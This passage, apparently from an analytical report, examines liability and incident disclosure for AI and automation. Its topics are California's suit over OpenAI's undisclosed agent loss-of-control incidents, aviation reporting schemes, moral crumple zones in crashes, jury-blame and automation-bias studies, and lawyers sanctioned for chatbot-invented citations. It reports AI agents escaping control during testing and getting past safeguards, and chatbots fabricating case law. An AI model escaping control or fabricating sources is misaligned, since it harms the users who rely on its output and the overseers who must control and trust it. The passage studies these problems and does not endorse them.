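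But California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also says OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages.

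OpenAI, by contrast, says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also says it has cooperated with the attorney general and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Two months before the suit, OpenAI announced a voluntary system for disclosing misaligned model behaviour and released six reports (OpenAI, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*).

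The gap between 27 and 80 could exist without concealment, since the two counts may use different definitions and some incidents may have been trivial or still under investigation. If the counts are comparable, outside researchers could learn from only about a third of the incidents. They also had no way to know how many were missing, because OpenAI decided what to publish under its own system.

If California wins, the lesson for other developers will depend on what the court punishes. A ruling about broken promises and hidden incidents would make candour safer by comparison, but one that relies heavily on OpenAI's research could make candour riskier, even if the judge didn't intend it.

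The state wants to fine each of two defendants $2,500 per violation, a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size. Eighty incidents would come to $400,000 if the court counted each as one violation, but it could count differently and reach a much larger sum. OpenAI probably has more to fear from the other remedies, which include giving up profits and a court order to change how it works.

On the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). The attorney general had been investigating since September, so the threat of blame may have contributed to the decision, but OpenAI could also have planned the change because of the break-in.

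### Making it cheaper to report than to hide

Several American states have passed laws requiring AI developers to disclose their most serious incidents. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

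Whether a company obeys a reporting rule depends partly on how much the report would cost it. Suppose reporting an incident would raise the example company's q from 0.5 to 0.7, because future victims could point to the report. That adds $40,000 a year to its expected damages. If we count one year of these damages, a $1 million fine for hiding the incident is enough to make the company report it, as long as the company thinks its chance of being caught is above 4%. If the report would cost $2 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the same fine would not be enough even if the company were certain to be caught.

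Regulators could also set lower penalties for companies that report their own incidents. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that this need not weaken deterrence. Suppose a company that hides an incident has a 30% chance of paying a $1 million penalty, which is an expected cost of $300,000. If the penalty for a reported incident is $290,000, the company will report it. The company still expects to pay nearly as much per incident as before, so it has nearly the same reason to prevent incidents.

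The discount must also offset the other consequences of reporting. If a report would also bring $200,000 in lawsuits that the company could otherwise avoid, the penalty for reporting must be below $100,000. A regulator that can reduce its own fine but can't prevent those lawsuits may be unable to make reporting less expensive than staying silent.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has dealt with the same problem for half a century. In December 1974 an airliner descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

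The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots had reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the scheme. Its staff remove identifying details from each report and warn the FAA and others about hazards.

A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns about it some other way. This encourages pilots to report near misses. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has recently broken the rules may not qualify.

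Evidence from Denmark suggests that such protection increases reporting. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, and promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment to those who complied. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003). Because the requirement and the protection began together, either could have caused some of the increase. Reports can reveal hazards that would otherwise go unfixed, but these figures don't show how many collisions they prevented.

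AI developers could use a similar scheme for tests in which an agent gets past a safeguard but harms nobody. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). But employees who use it still report to their employer, much as pilots once had to report to the FAA. A scheme run by a neutral body could protect employees' identities and share the lessons with rival companies, which may be using the same kind of safeguard.

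Aviation's rules protect individuals from punishment, and protecting a whole company from paying for harm would be a much larger step. A narrower option is to stop claimants from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. American law already keeps air accident investigators' official findings out of damages suits in this way. Under such a rule, a company would lose less by reporting but would still have to pay if its carelessness hurt someone.

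A confidential reporting scheme would be harder to apply to AI because the victims may not know that anything happened. A plane crash is obvious, but a company whose systems an AI agent has entered undetected might learn of it only from the developer's report. The scheme would have to require the developer to notify anyone affected, because otherwise the protection meant to encourage candour would help hide the harm.

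## What happens when the nearest human takes the blame?

Aviation's reporting scheme protects pilots who admit to accidental violations, but it doesn't cover accidents. After a crash, people often blame the pilot first, even if a computer did most of the flying. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that automation makes this likely, because as a machine takes over more of a task, the person beside it controls less of what happens but stays responsible for it. The person who takes the blame may therefore be unable to prevent the next accident.

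The term "moral crumple zone" comes from car design. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish thinks this can happen by accident as well as on purpose.

She finds this mismatch in American aviation rules. For decades, a federal regulation upheld by the courts has made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. Over the same period, autopilots have taken over more of each flight. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails to cope, only the pilot can be considered to have failed.

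Elish writes about how the press and the public see accidents, mostly in the United States. She leaves legal liability aside, though she expects public perceptions to influence official reports and, eventually, the law. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Early on March 28, 1979, two workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off part of the cooling system's water supply. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure but jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

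The operators now faced a mass of alarms. The control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the uranium in its core melted.

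Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". The operators did make things worse, and the plant might have recovered if they had left the pumps on. But the pipe had been clogging for weeks, and the managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. Engineers had also designed a control room that misled the operators, and making the operators more afraid of blame would not have fixed the misleading gauge.

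Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without them, so it disconnected, and the plane also lost the protections that normally prevent a pilot from stalling it. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, although a pilot has to push it down to recover from a stall.

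The cockpit made the mistake harder to notice. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the control sticks what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

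Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. French investigators listed the plane's feedback to the pilots, the crew's training and the crew's response among the causes. American news coverage focused on the crew.

The pilots had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since they had several minutes and a standard way to recover. Elish argues that automation had left them badly prepared to use that control. The two junior pilots had spent most of their hours monitoring highly automated Airbus planes and had little practice at flying by hand. The threat of blame can't make up for that lack of practice during an emergency, but airlines can have pilots practice beforehand.

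Automated systems don't always produce a moral crumple zone. In six known accidents in the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses. The accidents occurred when a technician quickly typed an incorrect series of commands, but newspapers blamed the computer. The machine had indicated that it had delivered no dose, so the technician could not have known about the overdose. The accidents also became public only about two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of unfair blame right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has worked out what happened.

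### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

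| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software first detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The software registers that a collision is imminent and leaves it to Vasquez to act |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks back at the road |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer |

The software reclassified Herzberg several times but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had also set it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, even if braking would have softened the impact. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. The street lighting was good enough and her view was clear, so the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

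Uber had made a lapse like this both more likely and more dangerous. In autumn 2017, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had also deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. When Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on, the car avoided it in 17 of 20 runs, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. A camera filmed each safety driver, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. When they did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones.

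The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on Uber. He called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

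In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to naming Vasquez as the probable cause. The car had completed its test route 72 times without trouble, and he considers some loss of vigilance inevitable after that. This explains a wandering mind well, but it explains streaming a television show less well.

The company and the driver faced very different legal consequences. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and took its test cars off Arizona's roads, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

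### Why people monitor automation badly

Companies often add a human monitor because they believe a person will catch the machine's mistakes. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery reviews decades of research suggesting that people are poorly suited to this job.

The most obvious problem is inattention. People who only have to watch a machine gradually watch it less, especially if it rarely fails. In some of the studies Avery cites, nearly half of users noticed none of a machine's errors over a day of working with it. Better technology can therefore make people worse at monitoring it, because a safety driver who has gone thousands of miles without incident has little reason to expect trouble.

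People also **trust machines too much**. Clinicians, for instance, sometimes abandon a correct judgement to follow incorrect advice from a computer. Checking a machine's advice is particularly hard because the person checking has to decide whether the machine is wrong, often with less information than it has.

People's skills fade when a machine does the work. The person monitoring it then has to take over in the situations the machine could not handle, which tend to be the hardest.

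Finally, the **handover often comes too late**. Distracted drivers need more than five seconds to regain proper control of a car, and some studies found that it takes eight to forty seconds. In Tempe, the software left Vasquez 1.2 seconds. No driver who had been looking away could have recovered in that time, so she had a real chance of avoiding the crash only if she was already watching the road.

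One review of the research found that both beginners and experts become complacent, and that neither training nor instructions to check the machine's recommendations prevented it. Warning sounds, lights and vibrations don't reliably bring a driver's attention back either. Google's self-driving car project decided it couldn't solve the handover problem and aimed instead for cars that would never need a human to take over.

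### What misplaced blame does to incentives

The threat of blame prevents harm only if the person who faces it can affect the risk. Safety drivers can put their phones away, but they can't choose to stay fully alert for hundreds of hours, and they can't rewrite the software. Once they have done what they can, a heavier penalty won't make them more careful.

Blaming the operator can also make the company less careful. In the earlier example, a $40,000 fix halves a 2% yearly chance of a $10 million harm, which saves $100,000 a year for a company that pays for the whole harm. Suppose juries put 70% of the fault on the human operator, and each party pays only its own share. The fix now saves the company only $30,000 a year, so the company doesn't buy it. The operator couldn't install the fix, and almost no individual could pay the $7 million the operator would owe after an accident.

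In theory, wages could correct this. An operator who expected to pay for 70% of the harm would face $140,000 of expected liability a year, and would demand that much in extra pay. The fix would halve that extra pay, saving the company $70,000 in wages as well as $30,000 in damages, so the company would buy it. But few safety drivers could estimate these risks or bargain over them, and drivers would not demand extra pay for damages they could never afford.

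Companies can also learn the wrong lesson if they treat an accident as one person's failure. When Uber caught 18 drivers using phones, it fired nine and retrained nine, but it kept sending drivers out alone. After the crash, it put a second person in each car and monitored drivers' attention in real time. It also worked with Volvo to stop the two companies' radars from interfering with each other, so the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

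Uber changed its software too. The new version could predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, and it braked hard even when braking could only soften a crash. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a version from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and did not hit Herzberg. So Uber had been able to prevent this kind of crash without relying on anyone's attention, although it is easier to design software for an accident that has already happened.

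### Where observers put the blame

Elish chose famous accidents as her cases, and Avery calls her evidence anecdotal. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether people blame the human more than the machine.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to judge crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who could override the main one, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, only the backup made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian the main driver would have missed. In those stories, people blamed the backup about equally whether it was a human or a machine.

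In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, so both were at fault, as in Tempe. People blamed the human more, by about 17 points in the first study. A machine at the wheel received an average blame score of 57 if its backup was human, but 68 for the same mistake if its backup was another machine. Awad and colleagues ruled out the explanation that people excuse the machine because they consider it less able, since participants rated humans and machines as equally competent.

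The effect disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. For ordinary crashes, though, Awad and colleagues warn that juries could put too little pressure on the makers of cars that share control with a human, and suggest that safety regulation may be needed to compensate.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) seems to contradict this. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. But the difference was small, and each car in the stories had only one driver, so participants could not shift blame from the machine to a human backup. The two sets of results are mostly compatible if people judge a machine harshly when it drives alone and more leniently when a human could have stepped in. The results still conflict on mistakes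 made by only one driver, where Awad and colleagues found no difference between human and machine.

Avery had 30 Americans who were eligible for jury service read about 16 accidents in which a car's AI had told the human to take over. They rated who was at fault from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average rating was 12.5. They blamed the human more than the AI even in stories where the driver was out of practice or had only moments to react.

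Replacing "the AI" with its developers or the company that created it made little difference, with averages of 12.5 and 15.4 in separate groups of 30. This suggests people weren't sparing the AI simply because a machine can't be punished. In another experiment, when one human handed a decision to another, participants split the fault about equally.

The driving experiment probably exaggerates the bias. Participants first read that the AI had proved reliable in testing and on the road, which would make anyone more likely to blame the driver. In some stories the human had also been driving for at least half an hour before the accident, so it was reasonable to hold them responsible. In a further study, Avery found that teaching people about the problems with handovers might partly correct the bias.

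### When jurors cannot blame the AI

People also sometimes blame a generative AI system itself. A court cannot do that, because an AI system is not a legal person and has no money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to this blame when people have to assign it elsewhere.

The researchers recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, giving 398 records. The cases involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

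Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI in at least one case. One of them gave an AI 65% of the fault for deleting files and declined to separately blame the company that deployed it, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often moved its share of the blame to the victim or the user. Nguyen and colleagues count this in either 27% or 73% of the records that had blamed the AI, depending on what one thinks should have happened to that share. The table illustrates the difference with three participants who began with the same division of fault in the manuscript case. The last column shows what the deployer would pay towards a $100,000 loss if each party paid only for its own share.

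| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | $40,000 |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $55,000 |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $47,000 |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $30,000 |

Participant A assigned the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer. If that is the right answer, both B and C assigned some of the deployer's blame to others. By this measure, blame moved to the victim or user in 71 of 97 records (73%).

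But B only scaled up the three remaining shares so that they added up to 100% again. American courts usually do something similar when one of the responsible parties can't pay. If this is the right answer, only C moved blame to the victim and user. By this measure, it happened in 26 of 95 records, or 27%. (The calculation leaves out two records in which the AI had received all of the blame.)

The higher figure matters more for deterrence if the deployer controls what the AI does, since the AI's share then represents harm the deployer could have prevented. The lower figure is better evidence of bias, because it counts only people who changed the relative blame they gave the three remaining parties. C's answer is the most troubling for prevention, because the deployer gets less of the blame than it did when the AI was also blamed.

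The study had no comparison group. Every participant heard that the AI could not be at fault, so we don't know how many would have changed their answers anyway on a second attempt. The participants also didn't hear from lawyers or discuss the case with one another, as real jurors would. In two of the four cases, the researchers wrote the story so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm, which makes it reasonable to move blame elsewhere. But about three-quarters of the records that blamed the AI came from the other two cases.

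### When the operator is at fault, or the company pays anyway

Elish's concept applies to people with limited control over a system, but limited control can still be enough to prevent a particular accident. Vasquez could easily have left her phone alone, and threatening punishment is a reasonable way to discourage safety drivers from watching television. The threat is much less useful against the slow loss of attention that Green describes. A court concerned with prevention would hold the driver responsible for using her phone and ask the company why it had relied on one person's attention for so long.

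Blaming the operator doesn't always protect the company, either. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state eight days after the Tempe crash. Uber had settled with the family and changed its cars, software and staffing long before Vasquez pleaded guilty. Juries can also divide the blame. In 2025, a Florida jury assigned a third of the fault for a fatal crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver.

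An employer usually pays for an employee's carelessness at work as well as its own. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for all 64%. Under this rule, a jury that blames a safety driver too much and the company too little doesn't change what the company owes. In the example with the $40,000 fix, the company would pay the operator's 70% as well as its own 30%, so it would buy the fix. The operator might still be prosecuted, which is seriously unjust if the accident was beyond their control, but the prosecution doesn't reduce the company's financial reason to prevent the next accident.

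The rule helps only when the operator works for the AI company. The owner of a partly automated car is the manufacturer's customer, and a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis is probably employed by a hospital. Any fault a jury shifts to them can reduce what the AI company pays. The moral crumple zone therefore threatens deterrence more when companies sell products to the public than when they test systems with their own staff.

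Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for deployers and users who were careless with generative AI. If both were at fault, the victim could collect the user's share from the deployer. The researchers found little sign that jurors would abuse such a rule by inventing fault for a rich company. Learning about this rule, or others under which a small change in fault greatly changes the payment, rarely led participants to change their assessment of fault enough to trigger it.

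The proposal would not restore any blame that jurors move to the victim, because the victim's share reduces the award before anyone pays it. In 23 of the 97 records where the AI had received blame, only the victim's share rose enough to count as taking on some of the AI's blame.

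## When does holding users responsible make them check the AI's work?

Many people who use AI can catch its mistakes. A lawyer can look up a citation the AI supplied before filing it, and a recruiter can read an applicant's CV before trusting the AI's score. Threatening these users with blame could therefore prevent harm if it leads them to check. Psychologists study this effect in research on accountability, which means the expectation that you may have to justify a judgement to someone else.

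### Answering for a decision before and after making it

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. Accountability works best when people learn they will have to justify themselves before they form an opinion, and when they don't know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, and judges how people decided more than how the decision turned out.

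*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested what people do when these conditions fail. People who knew their audience's views tended to adopt them. People who didn't know those views, and hadn't yet committed themselves, tried to anticipate objections. People who had already taken a position spent their effort defending it. By this account, a recruiter whose boss loves the new hiring software will tend to accept its scores, and one who has already rejected an applicant will look for reasons to justify the rejection.

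Calling people to account after a bad outcome can make them cling to the decision that led to it. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of an earlier article by Tetlock, describes experiments in which people who had to answer for a failing decision became more committed to it.

A lawsuit comes after the harm, when the user has a strong motive to defend what they did. But users know beforehand that they could be sued, which can still encourage them to check the AI's answer if they think of the risk while reading it.

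People can answer for the outcome of a decision or for the process behind it. A recruiter who answers for outcomes takes the blame if a new employee performs badly, even if nobody could have predicted it. One who answers for process has to show how they compared the applicants. Lerner and Tetlock favour process accountability, but three experiments in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that it consistently improved judgement in simple tasks but lost its advantage in complex ones. It can also become record-keeping to avoid blame if the recruiter only has to tick a box marked "reviewed".

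Adding more overseers doesn't necessarily help either. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock warned that having to satisfy many audiences at once can cause "analysis paralysis".

### Experiments with automated aids

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to follow a wrong instruction from the machine even though better evidence is available.

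Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes a test of both errors with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

On six occasions the aid failed to alert students to an event. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these events on average, while students without one missed only 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

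Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, then used a similar task to test whether accountability reduces these errors. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than students who weren't accountable. Holding students accountable for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not help in the same way. In a workplace, an employee who answers to one manager for mistakes and another for throughput may respond mainly to the manager who tracks throughput.

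The effect was weaker among professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable. This made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because airline pilots already answer for their flying. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. Feeling accountable may have made these people check more, or conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

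A smaller experiment suggests that accountability helps most when the machine is often wrong. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat with the help of an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

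The closest recent test with AI had a less encouraging result. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. Participants saw scores from a dashboard presented as AI, which overrated two applicants and underrated one for each job. They could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed profiles.

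One group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning. Another group read that they should check the relevant information and that similar systems had made errors. A third group read only about how the dashboard worked.

The first group felt more responsible. On a five-point scale, their agreement that responsibility had led them to check averaged 3.5, compared with 2.6 in the third group. But their clicks and time on the profiles showed no more checking than in the third group. People who had read about errors did check more. Across the whole experiment, people who looked at more profile pages chose better applicants.

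Each group had about 30 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect of responsibility. The participants also had nothing to lose, unlike a recruiter who might be sued. Even so, the result suggests that warning users that a system may make mistakes can do more than telling them they are responsible for the decision.

Whether people check and correct work also depends on the effort or cost involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. SUCCESS reports research in which 98% of managers in one group asked for an additional review when it was free, but only 45% did when it carried a cost.

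Some of the laboratory evidence may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was weak or absent when experts worked on realistic tasks, and suggested that participants in other studies had no incentive to check the AI's advice. If so, holding users responsible might make them check much more carefully. But experts also know more than paid volunteers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of motivation from that of skill. A randomised trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, could help because it varies whether people are accountable for an AI forecasting tool's errors, but it runs until December 2027.

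### When the machine narrows the choice

Companies can also prevent mistakes by limiting what users can do. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects people's sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI could grey out some as unsafe, so different groups had six, four, two or one to choose from.

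In the first nine videos, the AI never removed the correct action, so people left with one option were the most accurate. They also decided fastest. People with two options weren't significantly more accurate than people with six. In the tenth video, every option led to a crash, so that everyone would have one to judge.

Participants who had only one option felt less responsible than the other groups, and felt that they had caused less and understood less. Those with two, four or six options felt about equally responsible, so a company can apparently remove several bad options without making users feel less responsible. But in this experiment, safety improved only when the AI left participants a single option.

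The participants who felt less responsible were mostly right. Someone who can only press one button adds little to safety, and blaming them for the crash would give them no useful reason to act differently. Participants could still reject the AI's recommendation, but they did so in less than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting everything did nothing to save the drone.

Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, but none of the participants faced a penalty. A person can also feel responsible without being ready to act. In a survey described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, people accepted responsibility for operating an autonomous car, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control in an emergency.

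### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers' use of chatbots tests whether real penalties make users check the AI's work. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and quotations. A lawyer can catch this by looking up each case in a legal database. If the lawyer doesn't, the opposing side or the judge can prove the error the same way, and the lawyer usually pays the penalty personally. The five conditions for blame to work are therefore about as close to being met here as they ever are.

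In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline, for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The programmer Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, and now calls that hope naive.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It held 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

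Penalties are usually modest. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) puts the range at $1,000 to $15,000 as of early 2025. A Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Some judges go further. One in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

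A small fine may not make checking worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawyer on a fixed fee values an hour at $300 and needs ten minutes to confirm that every cited case exists, so the check costs $50. If one draft in 50 cites a nonexistent case and judges catch half of them, a lawyer who skips the check has a 1% chance of being caught, and a $3,000 fine adds only $30 to the expected cost of skipping it. If embarrassment and lost clients bring the total loss to $20,000, the expected cost is $200, and the lawyer checks. But reading every case to see whether it supports the argument would take three hours, worth $900, and avoiding a $200 expected loss would not justify that.

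Holding lawyers responsible for AI errors could lead them to remove the errors that are easiest to prove and leave subtler ones. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his brief did not exist. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of what the cases had decided. He chaired his firm's committee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees, so ignorance is a poor explanation. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm. His correction looks like the defensive behaviour that Tetlock and colleagues found in people already committed to a position.

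The threat of a penalty may not make some people check the AI's work, because they don't expect to be punished or don't realise they are using AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that most AI errors in British courts in 2026 came from people representing themselves, often in employment disputes. They have no law licence to lose, and many have probably never heard of a lawyer being fined. The report also describes a senior prosecutor who cited an imaginary case, which the Guardian understood came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. People who don't think of a search engine as AI may not apply the caution they have learned to use with chatbots.

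### Why the count cannot measure deterrence

A growing number of cases might suggest that sanctions don't work. But Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, says that the database does not track all use of AI in court filings, so it can't show what share of AI-assisted filings go wrong. The number of cases found depends on four things:

cases found = N × h × m × d

N is the number of filings that people draft with AI, h is the share of those drafts that contain an invented citation, m is the share of those inventions that people fail to remove, and d is the share of the unremoved ones that a court catches and the database includes. Fear of sanctions should mainly reduce m. The numbers in the table are hypothetical.

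| | Drafted with AI (N) | Drafts with an invention (h) | Not removed (m) | Found (d) | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100,000 | 10% | 5% | 20% | 100 |
| Year 2: more AI use, more careful lawyers | 800,000 | 10% | 2.5% | 20% | 400 |
| Year 3: better AI, less careful lawyers | 800,000 | 4% | 4% | 20% | 256 |

In Year 2, the share of fabrications that lawyers miss halves, but the number of cases quadruples. In Year 3, lawyers become less careful and the number of cases falls.

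The real count may now be falling too. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth, as of late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, which reduce h, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

Part of the fall may come from delays in recording cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390 of the database's 2,334 cases, which leaves 944 for earlier years. In mid-December 2025, the database held only 690 cases. Charlotin probably added most of the other 254 later, so the counts for the latest quarters may grow as well.

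Users still need to check the answers that better tools give. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialised legal research systems gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. These systems look up real documents before answering, so their mistakes may be harder to notice than an invented case.

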